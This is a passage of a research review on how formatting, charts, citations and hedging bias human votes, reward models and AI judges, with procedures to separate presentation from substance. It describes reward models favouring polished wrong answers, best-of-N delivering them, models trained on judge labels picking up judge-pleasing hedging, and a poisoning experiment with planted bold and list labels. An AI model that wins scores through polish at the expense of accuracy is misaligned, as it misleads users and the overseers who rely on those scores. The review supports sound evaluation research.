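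Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. If formatting mainly distorts the ranking, removing it should bring the ranking closer to the models' order on these tests. The table gives the rank correlation for each benchmark, where 1 means the two orders are identical.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Models compared | Unadjusted votes | Formatting adjusted | Formatting, length and language adjusted |
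|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | A mix of tasks | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
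| Aider Polyglot | Programming in several languages | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but each 95% interval for the change included zero. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest test, the change was −0.014, with an interval from −0.079 to +0.054. The seven declines are not independent, because the comparisons use the same votes and many of the same models. A few models that the adjustment placed badly could therefore lower several correlations at once.

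Voters on the public site misplaced two of Google's models in this way. They put the older Gemini 2.5 Flash ten places ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Flash scores 140.3 on the Epoch index and Pro scores 154.9. The adjustment widened the gap to fifteen places. The index has no matching scores for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so we can't use it to test whether the most striking moves in the public ranking were improvements.

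These results count against the idea that formatting is a large distortion unrelated to ability, since removing such a distortion should have raised the correlations with the benchmarks. But they don't show that voters are judging well, because models that people rated highly also tended to use more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60. If capable models happen to use more bold text, voters who simply like bold text will favour capable models by accident, and the unadjusted ranking will agree better with the benchmarks than the adjusted one.

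When Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA with LMArena's rankings, which also come from votes, the formatting adjustment slightly raised all four correlations, though these increases could also be due to chance. The researchers recommend that sites publish adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side, which seems right while nobody knows how much of the difference is bias. Both explanations can also be true of a single vote. A voter may like a list because it makes the steps clear, and fail to notice that one of the steps is wrong.

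### Citations that don't support the claim

A link can look convincing without supporting the claim beside it, but researchers can check whether it supports the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on AI models that search the web and cite what they find. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models over seven weeks on the Chatbot Arena site.

People tended to prefer answers with more citations. Each additional standard deviation of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, which would raise an answer's chance of winning an even contest to about 55%. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to compare each claim with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

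The correlation between irrelevant citations and votes resembles overrating more closely than anything in the formatting data, because an irrelevant citation gives a reader no good reason to believe the claim. But answers that make more claims will have more citations of every kind, and voters may have liked the detail. Some of the pages classed as irrelevant were loosely related to the claim or supported nearly all of it. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. The experiments described earlier, which added links without changing the text, are better evidence that links themselves raise trust.

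Voters on the site also responded to substance. Miroyan and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, hiding the citations so that they couldn't influence the vote. People had no clear preference overall, but when they had asked for a fact, they chose the version with search significantly more often, presumably because its answers were more precise or up to date.

The researchers also had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement is reasonable, since the person who asked a question knows best what they wanted. But even without bias, a single vote is a noisy guide to quality.

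### Votes on web pages and images

Arena also runs votes on websites, images and videos made by AI, but its ranking history has no style-controlled versions for these. It does have style-controlled rankings for vision and documents, but there the user supplies a picture or PDF and the models reply in text. Arena lists no separate ranking for factual answers with charts or diagrams, although votes on those would bear most directly on whether polished visuals hide mistakes.

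Removing the effect of appearance from votes on websites would make little sense, because appearance is part of the task. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, which describes Arena's web-development votes, defines the task as including whatever a model needs to make an appealing application that works as the user intended. An attractive page with a faulty savings calculator could therefore beat a plain page whose calculator works correctly. Removing the effect of appearance would also make little sense for images, where looks are a large part of what the user asked for.

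Extending style control to charts in factual answers would be harder than counting headings, because a chart adds claims to the answer, whereas bold text only emphasises existing words. If a site adjusted for the number of charts, a chart that shows the mistake in the savings answer would lose as much credit as a decorative one. The site would need to judge what each chart adds before deciding how much of its appeal to remove.

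Text formatting is also an uncertain guide to how large a chart's effect would be. The 19% figure is for a moderate difference in the amount of bold text, whereas an answer either has a chart or doesn't. Leviathan and colleagues' raters chose formatted text over completely unformatted text more than 80% of the time, far above the 54.3% that 19% higher odds would give. But in the experiments described earlier, some decoration lowered trust, so a more elaborate visual could also lose votes.

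## Tests of reward models and automated judges

The effect of presentation is easier to test with reward models and automated judges than with votes on comparison sites. Nobody controls what the two answers in a vote contain, and a person who has read an answer as plain text will recognise it when it comes back as a web page. AI scorers can score each answer afresh, so researchers can give them the same answer in many versions and see what changes the score.

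### The four-version test

The basic test uses a question with a known answer. The researcher writes one correct reply and one wrong reply, makes a plain and a polished version of each without changing any claims, and has the model score all four. For the savings question, the correct versions would give a little over 14 years and the wrong versions 20. Each polished version would chart the sums that its plain version sets out in words. The scores below are invented.

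| | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| Wrong answer | 0.2 | 1.1 | +0.9 |
| Effect of correctness | +0.8 | +0.5 | |

Polish adds 0.75 points on average and correctness adds 0.65, so presentation counts for slightly more than truth. The polished wrong answer also scores 0.1 points higher than the plain correct one. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that lead into a predicted preference:

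$$P(\text{wrong, polished} \succ \text{correct, plain}) = \sigma(1.1 - 1.0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1}} \approx 0.525$$

The model therefore predicts that raters would pick a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one 52.5% of the time. It predicts that they would pick the correct answer 69% of the time if both answers were plain, and 62% if both were polished.

Polish raised both scores, much as a lower acceptance threshold would in a human rater. It also narrowed the gap between the right and wrong answers from 0.8 to 0.5, which resembles poorer discrimination. A helpful chart should widen that gap. The polished wrong answer beat the plain correct one only because the gap narrowed. If polish had added only 0.6 points to the wrong answer, that answer would have scored 0.8 and lost.

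The correct polished answer still scores highest of the four, so training would push an AI system towards it if the system could produce it. The danger comes when the system can't, for example because it lacks the figures for a chart.

A bad result on this test shows that a scorer reacts to presentation, but not that it learned to do so from human ratings or that training on its scores makes answers less accurate. There is less evidence for those two claims.

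### Markup and the page a reader sees

Most of the reward models in these tests read only text. They receive bold text as words between pairs of asterisks, a heading as a line that starts with a hash sign, and a web page as code, while the people who voted saw the finished formatting. Because the training data pair the asterisks with the votes, a reward model can learn, without processing an image of bold type, that answers with asterisks tend to win.

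*SteerRM* (2026) describes a feature inside a reward model that responds to the double asterisks used for bold text, even in texts as unrelated as staff introductions and house advertisements. Such formatting features transferred well between models. Researchers can therefore measure bias toward formatting by counting symbols. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts the double asterisks in each answer.

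A text-only model cannot check whether a chart's labels overlap, whether its colours clash or whether the chart appears at all. In *WebVR* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models recreate web pages from videos, a judge that received only the code could give a high score to a page that came out blank. Judges matched human assessments somewhat better when they saw a video of the page (79.3%) than when they read its code (76.7%).

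Tests of text-only reward models provide evidence about bold text, headings and lists, but little evidence about attractive charts. However, if voters liked charts, a reward model could learn to favour chart code in general, and would then reward the code whether or not it drew anything sensible.

### How reward models react to formatting

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran a larger form of the four-version test in *RM-Bench*. They collected a correct and a wrong answer to each of more than 1,300 questions on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. Each answer came in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. A scorer that ignored style would be equally accurate whether the correct or the wrong answer was more elaborate.

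The table shows how often three of the reward models gave the correct answer the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the best overall average of nearly 40 models, but when the wrong answer was more elaborate, its accuracy was worse than guessing, at 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did best when the correct answer was plainer, so a bias toward elaborate answers is common among reward models but not inevitable.

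Much of this is an effect of length. In the general-knowledge questions, the short correct answers averaged 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, so the short ones had to leave things out. The right-hand column averages three comparisons, and only the one between a detailed plain answer and a detailed formatted one comes close to changing formatting alone.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, correctness raised a reward model's score by only 0.01. A correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition scored 4.48. The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it wrong, scored 4.47. When the wrong sentence also ended with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted chance that a rater would choose this longer, wrong sentence over the correct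 one is about 54%.

A reward model's separate score for correctness doesn't necessarily measure correctness. Nemotron gives each answer one score for correctness and another for verbosity, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on safety questions. In mathematics and programming, the scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

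These models are now old, but *Patterning in Practice* (2026) and *BiasReducer* (2026) still use RM-Bench to test corrections for bias.

Bharadwaj and colleagues varied five features one at a time: length, list formatting, technical jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Only list formatting is a kind of visual polish. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models and three automated judges.

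The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. They scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

The reward models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, by far their strongest preference in these figures, but people preferred lists about as often. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in only 12.6% of cases, the lowest rate for any feature. The models therefore matched human taste fairly well on lists, the one feature that readers can see at a glance. The experiment can't show whether that taste leads to mistakes, because it did not pair correct answers with wrong ones.

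### Judges that see images

More automated judges now accept images as well as text, so in principle they could assess a designed page as a reader sees it. But in most tests so far, the image is part of the question and the answers are ordinary text. These tests measure how well a judge checks text against an image, which it would also need to do when assessing an answer that contains a chart.

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that the image hardly affected some judges' choices. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the human preference 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 66.9% and 64.9%.

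The judges tended to choose the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or examples. One question was about the name of a park, which the photograph didn't show. The judge chose an answer that gave an invented name, supposedly written on a bench, over one that said the name wasn't shown. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the name could not be determined.

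Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they had preferred the less informative one, a gap of 59.0 percentage points. That gap may be inflated because the same model decided which answers were more informative, but there were also gaps of 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 52.9 points for Llama 3.2 Vision.

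Longer answers usually contain more information, which could account for the gap. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the gap shrank to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and 33.7 for Gemini, so length explains some of the bias but not most of it.

The usual instructions for such judges partly explain the result, since they ask for depth and level of detail as well as accuracy. But people working from the same criteria rejected the detailed mistakes. Extra detail is substance rather than polish, but the finding still matters for visuals because a chart makes an answer look more informative, and a judge that gives credit for apparent information without checking it could give credit for an invented chart.

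Zou and colleagues reduced the problem by having the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into one reference answer, and compare the originals with it. GPT-4o's overall agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. When the less informative answer was better, agreement rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Automated judges sometimes misjudge answers about images that they can read correctly. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) changed details such as colours or counts in correct answers, so that the reasoning still read well but contradicted the image. One judge failed to rank the correct answer above the altered one in 30.5% of pairs. In more than half of those failures, it answered correctly when asked about the image directly.

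Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, come closest to measuring overrating the way it is measured in human raters. They kept the image, question and answer fixed, and added or removed a written explanation. Across 14 judges, a plain explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 57.6% to 70.3% and acceptance of correct ones from 76.7% to 87.4%. The judges' average threshold for accepting an answer ($c$) fell by 0.39, while their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones ($d'$) showed no clear change.

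An explanation adds claims, so this effect too is one of substance. When Cai and colleagues instead added generic filler that looked like an explanation but contained nothing about the question, judges became slightly stricter, which counts against the idea that they become lenient whenever an answer looks fuller. Two of the proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they included an explanation. The eight open-source judges shifted most towards acceptance, with their rejection rate for wrong answers falling by about 20 percentage points.

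In a November 2026 experiment reported in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues rewrote 96 answers to questions about images, using fixed rules meant to change the style but not the facts. The rules changed "there is" to "there appears to be", added an opening such as "Based on the visual information in the image", and added a sentence of empty praise for the image at the end. Three recent judges scored both versions.

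| Judge | Original score | Restyled score | Original answers flagged as containing invented content | Restyled answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 63.5% | 60.4% |

All three models gave the restyled answers significantly higher scores, but their verdicts changed only slightly. The falls in the last two columns amount to a net change of three of the 96 answers for Gemini and GPT-5.5, and one for Claude.

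The rewording also changed the factual claims slightly, which the design was meant to avoid. "There appears to be a dog" commits the writer to less than "there is a dog", so a judge could reasonably be easier on a hedged mistake than on a flat one. The opening phrase and the empty closing sentence don't alter the claims, but the experiment applied all the changes together, so their effects can't be separated. The experiment is good evidence that current judges react to wording, but only indirect evidence about visuals.

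Hwang, Lee and colleagues found in *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) that changes to an image can inflate the score an AI judge gives it.

Lin and Tang (2026), in *MM-ReportBench*, tested judges on reports, which are much closer to designed answers. Twenty AI models wrote the reports from real business and public data, and those that could make charts included them. A single judge scoring the whole report gave scores 8 to 12 points higher, out of 100, than separate judges for the text and the charts. Lin and Tang warn that when one judge scores everything, attractive charts can make up for poorly supported text, and the reverse. This would be a halo effect, but they did not test for it by varying the charts while keeping the text the same. Their separate judges also made detailed checks, such as comparing the plotted values with the source table, and stricter checking could lower scores without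 any halo effect. Such checks are needed, since 38.5% of the reports contained invented or wrong numbers.

### Whether scorers learned this from people

A reward model that favours lists may have learned to do so from human ratings, and Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for signs of this preference in training data. Their four reward models had all trained on the same preference dataset. In the sample they examined, annotators favoured lists, as described earlier, and when only one answer contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

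The training data may explain the reward models' preferences about lists, which match people's in direction and are similar in strength. The match is weaker for the other features. In the controlled pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The small tilt toward jargon in the training data (54.4%) is unlikely to fully explain the models' preference for it, unless training magnifies small tilts.

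A reward model can learn to favour formatting from a few false labels, according to an experiment in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025). The researchers added false labels to clean training data, so that 0.7% of the training pairs favoured a bold version of an answer over an identical version without bold, and another 1.4% favoured a list. The trained model scored the bold version higher 89.0% of the time and the list higher 92.5% of the time.

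So few planted pairs can have such a large effect because the two answers in each pair have the same words, so the model can fit the label only by giving more points for formatting. In an ordinary pair, many differences between the answers could account for the choice. The model keeps favoring formatting if little else in the data contradicts that preference. Removing suspicious pairs from the data reduced the bias only partly and made the reward model noticeably worse on a general test.

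The planted labels show that a reward model can learn a strong preference for formatting from a small number of records. But those labels came from researchers, not raters. Real preference data rarely contain pairs that differ only in bold type, and they include many votes that go against this preference. *BiasReducer* collects such votes from LMArena's 140,000 published conversations, taking cases where the voter rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that had learned only to prefer long, formatted answers would predict every one of these votes incorrectly.

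Some of the AI judges' reactions probably don't come from people. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported more errors in cautiously worded answers, whereas Liang and colleagues' three AI judges gave hedged answers better scores. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose. Liang and colleagues also examined a large set of preferences labelled by an earlier AI judge, GPT-4V. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging phrases as the rejected ones. Developers who replace human raters with AI judges to save money may therefore end up favouring different kinds of answers.

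### Retraining to ignore presentation

If training data can teach a reward model to favour lists, different data should be able to undo that preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues started from pairs in which neither answer had the feature the model favoured. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, kept the other answer labelled as better, and trained the reward models further on these pairs.

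On average, conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives these reductions as 6.9% and 10.6%, but both are percentage points. The relative reductions are a little over a sixth and about half. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

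Nearly all of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness. For lists, the models' rate of disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −5.4 to +14.9 points, so the rise could be due to chance. A real rise would be plausible because the models already favored lists about as much as people did, and the new data always put the list in the losing answer. Such data teaches a model to penalize lists, when it should ignore lists that add nothing and reward those that help.

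The method in Srivastava, Singh and colleagues' *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) avoids this by never naming the features to ignore. A language model first lists the qualities that a good answer to the question should have, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse on one of those qualities. In the savings case, it might add the $50-a-year mistake to the correct answer. The reward model trains on pairs of original and rewritten answers, with the better version marked as the winner, which makes it more sensitive to the listed qualities.

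A second kind of pair teaches the model what to ignore. The researchers take two existing answers, attach them to an unrelated question, and label the result a tie. Put the plain and polished savings answers under a question about pruning roses, and neither is any use. Any points that the model gives the polished one must come from something other than how well it answers the question. For these ties, training minimises

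$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. This penalty is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to about 1.13 when either answer leads by 2 points.

In principle, the approach suits visuals fairly well. When the question is about roses, a decorative chart and an informative one are equally useless. When it is about savings, the informative chart can still earn points for clarity or accuracy if those qualities are on the list. Srivastava and colleagues tested only text, so they haven't shown that the approach works for visuals.

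RewardBench is a general test of whether reward models pick the better answer. With the method, one model's accuracy on it was 87.8%, compared with 82.5% with an earlier correction. Accuracy rose most on safety, from 74.7% to 87.1%, and on reasoning, from 87.3% to 94.4%. The Bradley–Terry version of the same model improved less overall, from 83.5% to 85.5%, and its accuracy on the hardest chat questions fell from 69.2% to 65.8%.

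The researchers also tested the method on answers rewritten in 23 ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. The new method did better than the earlier correction on 21 of them, but its accuracy still fell by 19.8% on the rewritten answers, compared with 21.5% for the earlier correction. Most of its advantage on these answers therefore comes from its higher accuracy on the original ones, and only a little from greater resistance to irrelevant changes. The ties did help, since every version of the method that included them did better than one trained only on the improved and worsened answers.

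### Whether training on the scores makes answers less accurate

A scorer's bias matters in practice only if it changes the answers people receive. This can happen through training or through best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers and delivers the one with the highest score.

Best-of-N shows how much harm a small bias could do in the worst case. With the invented scores used earlier, if a system cannot make a correct chart, it might produce the plain correct answer half the time and the polished wrong answer half the time. With one attempt, half of its answers are wrong. With two, it delivers the correct answer only if both attempts are correct, so 75% of its answers are wrong. With four, about 94% are wrong. The polished wrong answer scores only 0.1 points higher, but best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer however small its lead. If the system could also make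 the correct polished version, more attempts would make it more likely to deliver that version.

Liu and colleagues offer some evidence from real training. They compared four reward models, trained on different preference datasets, with four language models trained using them. The language models tended to do better on tests of mathematics, programming and safety when their reward models did better on RM-Bench. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), which falls short of the usual threshold for significance. The comparison also can't isolate formatting as the cause, because it included only four reward models and their training data differed in many ways.

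Srivastava and colleagues tested best-of-N selection with up to 32 attempts per question. Across all the RewardBench questions, with 32 attempts at each, the answers their reward model selected beat those selected by an ordinary reward model in 44.8% of comparisons, lost in 21.9% and tied in the rest. However, GPT-4 judged these comparisons and may have its own biases. The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are more convincing because the correct answers are known. The new reward model consistently picked more correct solutions than the others. This gain may come as much from the training pairs that trained it to detect factual errors as from those that trained it to ignore presentation.

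In the most direct test, Liang and colleagues trained models on a judge's preferences and then counted errors without using a judge. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. The preference labels came from GPT-4V and favoured hedging. After training on these labels, LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedging phrases as before.

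For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained the same models with their own labels, based on a measure of how much the image supports each answer. The table shows the share of image descriptions that mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the image.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the judge's labels | Trained on image-support labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.8% | 52.0% | 29.0% |
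| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 58.2% | 49.6% | 36.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 34.4% | 38.0% | 29.8% |

Both LLaVA models became more accurate after training on the judge's labels, although the smaller one also picked up phrases the judge scored highly. The covariance formula allows this, since a scorer can reward style and still reward accuracy enough to improve it. InternVL3-8B became slightly less accurate. It made far fewer mistakes before training, so it may have had less to gain from the labels, but one model is too little evidence to support that explanation.

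Training on the image-support labels gave better results in every row, though part of the LLaVA models' improvement came from saying less. On another benchmark, the smaller LLaVA model mentioned 48.0% of the objects in the images after this training, compared with 54.3% after training on the judge's labels. When Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison with preference pairs made from the model's own answers, coverage was almost the same, at 51.0% and 50.8%. The share of answers with invented content on that benchmark fell from 35.6% before training to 23.8% with the image-support labels and 28.7% with the judge's. Style may account for only part of this difference, since judges also misread images.

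## Rating procedures that separate presentation from substance

Developers who want raters to judge whether answers are right, and not just which they prefer, can change what they show raters, what they ask them, or how they check their work. They can also combine the five procedures below. Most of the evidence for these procedures comes from text, so it applies only indirectly to charts.

### Plain text before the finished page

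In this procedure, the rater first reads the answer as plain text, without images, colour or bold type, and records whether it is correct. The rater then sees the finished page and answers the same question again. The look of the page cannot affect the first verdict. If raters reject the 20-year savings answer as text but accept it as a page, the developer can see the page's effect. That change probably understates the effect on someone who sees only the page, since people tend to stand by a verdict they have already given.

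The support for having raters judge correctness before they see an answer's layout is an analogy with AI advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people relied less blindly on AI advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. In both cases, the person commits to a judgement before seeing what might sway it.

The procedure requires a second reading of every answer. Removing too much formatting can also make errors harder to find. Raters in Wen and colleagues' study found faults more easily in tidy programs than in tangled ones, so the plain version should keep its paragraphs, equations and numbered steps. The most serious drawback is that the plain version loses any claim that appears only in a chart.

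### One template for both answers

A developer can show both answers in the same font, column width and heading style, and redraw their charts in one standard design, so that neither answer wins because its page looks better. This is easy for text, since a program can apply the template. Charts are harder because redrawing one requires the numbers behind it, and an AI-generated picture of a chart may have none.

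Showing both answers in the same template removes differences in presentation, but raters may still overrate both answers. If the template is attractive, raters may accept wrong answers from both systems more readily, and the comparison will not reveal it. A template for judging correctness should therefore be plain. A shared template also hides real differences in how well the two systems organise a page, so a developer who cares about those has to collect separate ratings of the original answers.

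### Checking claims one at a time

Claim-by-claim checking makes raters examine each sentence of an answer, which they don't have to do to like the answer as a whole. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) divides the work into steps: split the answer into claims that make sense on their own, decide which are worth checking, find evidence, judge whether the evidence supports each claim, and correct the claims that fail. The researchers gave this work to ten people familiar with fact-checking, from master's students to professors, because some subjects require specialist knowledge even to search for evidence.

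People rarely verify a chatbot's answers unprompted. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 14 said they always did.

Jain and colleagues measured how accurately paid raters check claims one at a time. They had online workers research whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini was accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, so this method still leaves many mistakes. The workers completed about 25 ratings an hour. At that rate, getting three ratings for each sentence of a ten-sentence answer would take about 70 minutes of paid work.

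An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its repeated attempts agreed least, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its verdict. When they saw its reasoning, labels and confidence as well, they relied on the AI too much. But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse.

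Validation tools can help automated judges too. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI judges with these tools agreed with the correct labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered a good deal, so an improvement after adding a tool may not be due to the tool.

When a claim comes from a calculation, the relevant source is the calculation itself. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 90 people ten statements about an online shop's data, four of which were wrong. Participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

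| What participants saw | Correct statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statement and program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Statement and analysis steps, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

When people saw only the statement, they rated wrong statements higher than correct ones. The red highlighting produced the widest gap in favor of correct statements, but it marked where the errors were, so that result mainly shows that participants believed an accurate warning. The code carried no warning and still helped them tell correct statements from wrong ones, which is better evidence for giving raters the working behind a chart.

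### Separate scores for correctness and presentation

When raters score presentation and correctness separately, a rater who likes how the savings page looks can give it a high presentation score without marking its sum correct. This procedure takes the least work, but it helps only if raters don't let their opinion of the presentation affect the correctness score.

Scores for different qualities of an answer are often closely correlated in existing preference datasets. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate about 21,000 answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each answer had at least three annotators, and the team and its contractor threw out about half of all annotations. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943. That could be a halo effect, but a wrong answer is also less helpful, and Wang and colleagues think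 accuracy determined helpfulness because nearly all the answers were coherent. The annotators did not give every quality the same score, since helpfulness and verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06. None of the five scores was for visual polish, so the dataset can't show whether annotators would rate correctness independently of it.

Correlations in other datasets are usually lower. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.69 between fluency and adequacy in machine translation, but below 0.5 for most pairs of qualities across six kinds of writing task.

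The way researchers collect scores can make a large difference to how closely those scores correlate. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, had crowdworkers judge short texts that three systems had written from structured data. When the same worker scored everything in one task, naturalness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.54 on a six-point scale. When the researchers split the scores into separate tasks and hid the source data from people judging naturalness, the correlation fell to −0.01. Some of that fall may be noise, because workers barely agreed about naturalness on this scale. With the researchers' own ranking method, which produced better agreement, the correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.04.

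Informativeness and quality ratings remained strongly correlated (0.74) under the ranking method, even when collected in separate tasks. Novikova and colleagues suspect this is because workers saw the source data in both tasks. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a text-generation competition whose organisers hid the source data when collecting naturalness ratings. The equivalent for AI answers is to hide the design from the people who score correctness and have other people score the design.

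Giving correctness its own question on the same form offers less protection. Hosking and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each kind of error, but an answer's irrelevance still affected how annotators judged its factual accuracy. They suspect that annotators form a first impression and then read errors into answers they dislike. They think precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators might reduce this effect but not remove it.

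Instructions seem to change what annotators mention. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), where the guidelines directed annotators to focus on substance, only 5.9% of their written justifications mentioned style. Style may still have influenced them without their noticing.

Automated judges may need to rate presentation and substance separately even more than people do. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that scores for a summary's coherence and its consistency with the original text had a correlation of 0.315 for people and 0.979 for GPT-4 when it gave all its scores in one reply. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that GPT-4 judged factual accuracy better when a prompt covered nothing else. For infographics, *ShowTable* (2025) also uses a different method for each score, counting errors to score the facts and using a model trained to rate aesthetics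 to score the appearance.

There is also evidence against replacing comparisons with itemised scores. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, then asked practising lawyers to judge them. When lawyers chose the better of two documents, they picked the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. Scores from a detailed checklist ranked the pair as intended only 54.2% of the time and took more than twice as long to produce.

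This is a good reason to keep comparisons for work whose quality is hard to itemise. It is a weaker reason when an answer has a known error, because a vote for the better document doesn't show whether the rater chose it for its substance or its style. A developer could keep the advantages of comparison by showing raters both answers in plain text and asking only which is more accurate.

### Planted errors

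Planted errors measure how many mistakes raters still make despite the other procedures, which are meant to prevent them. The developer mixes answers containing known errors into the raters' normal work, along with correct versions of the same answers, and counts how often raters accept each version. The correct versions are essential because a rater who rejected everything would otherwise look perfect.

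Errors inserted for a test have to be as hard to spot as real ones. In Hosking and colleagues' attention check, workers preferred the genuine answer over one written for a different question more than 97% of the time. That shows they were paying attention, but it is little evidence that they would notice a wrong interest calculation.

Zheng and Ma (2022), in *Evaluating the Effect of Enhanced Text-Visualization Integration on Combating Misinformation*, planted errors in three short news stories with charts. One had a shortened axis, one had an upside-down axis, and one had text that contradicted its chart. Most of the 222 readers noticed nothing wrong. Notes on the chart, or highlighting that linked sentences to the matching parts of the chart, helped more readers notice the error and lowered the credibility of the text or chart, but most readers still missed it.

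Planted errors are better for comparing conditions than for grading individuals. If a rater accepts 8 of 20 planted wrong answers, the 95% interval for their true acceptance rate runs from roughly 20% to 60%. The developer also has to write the errors, replace them once raters recognise them, and keep them out of the training data.

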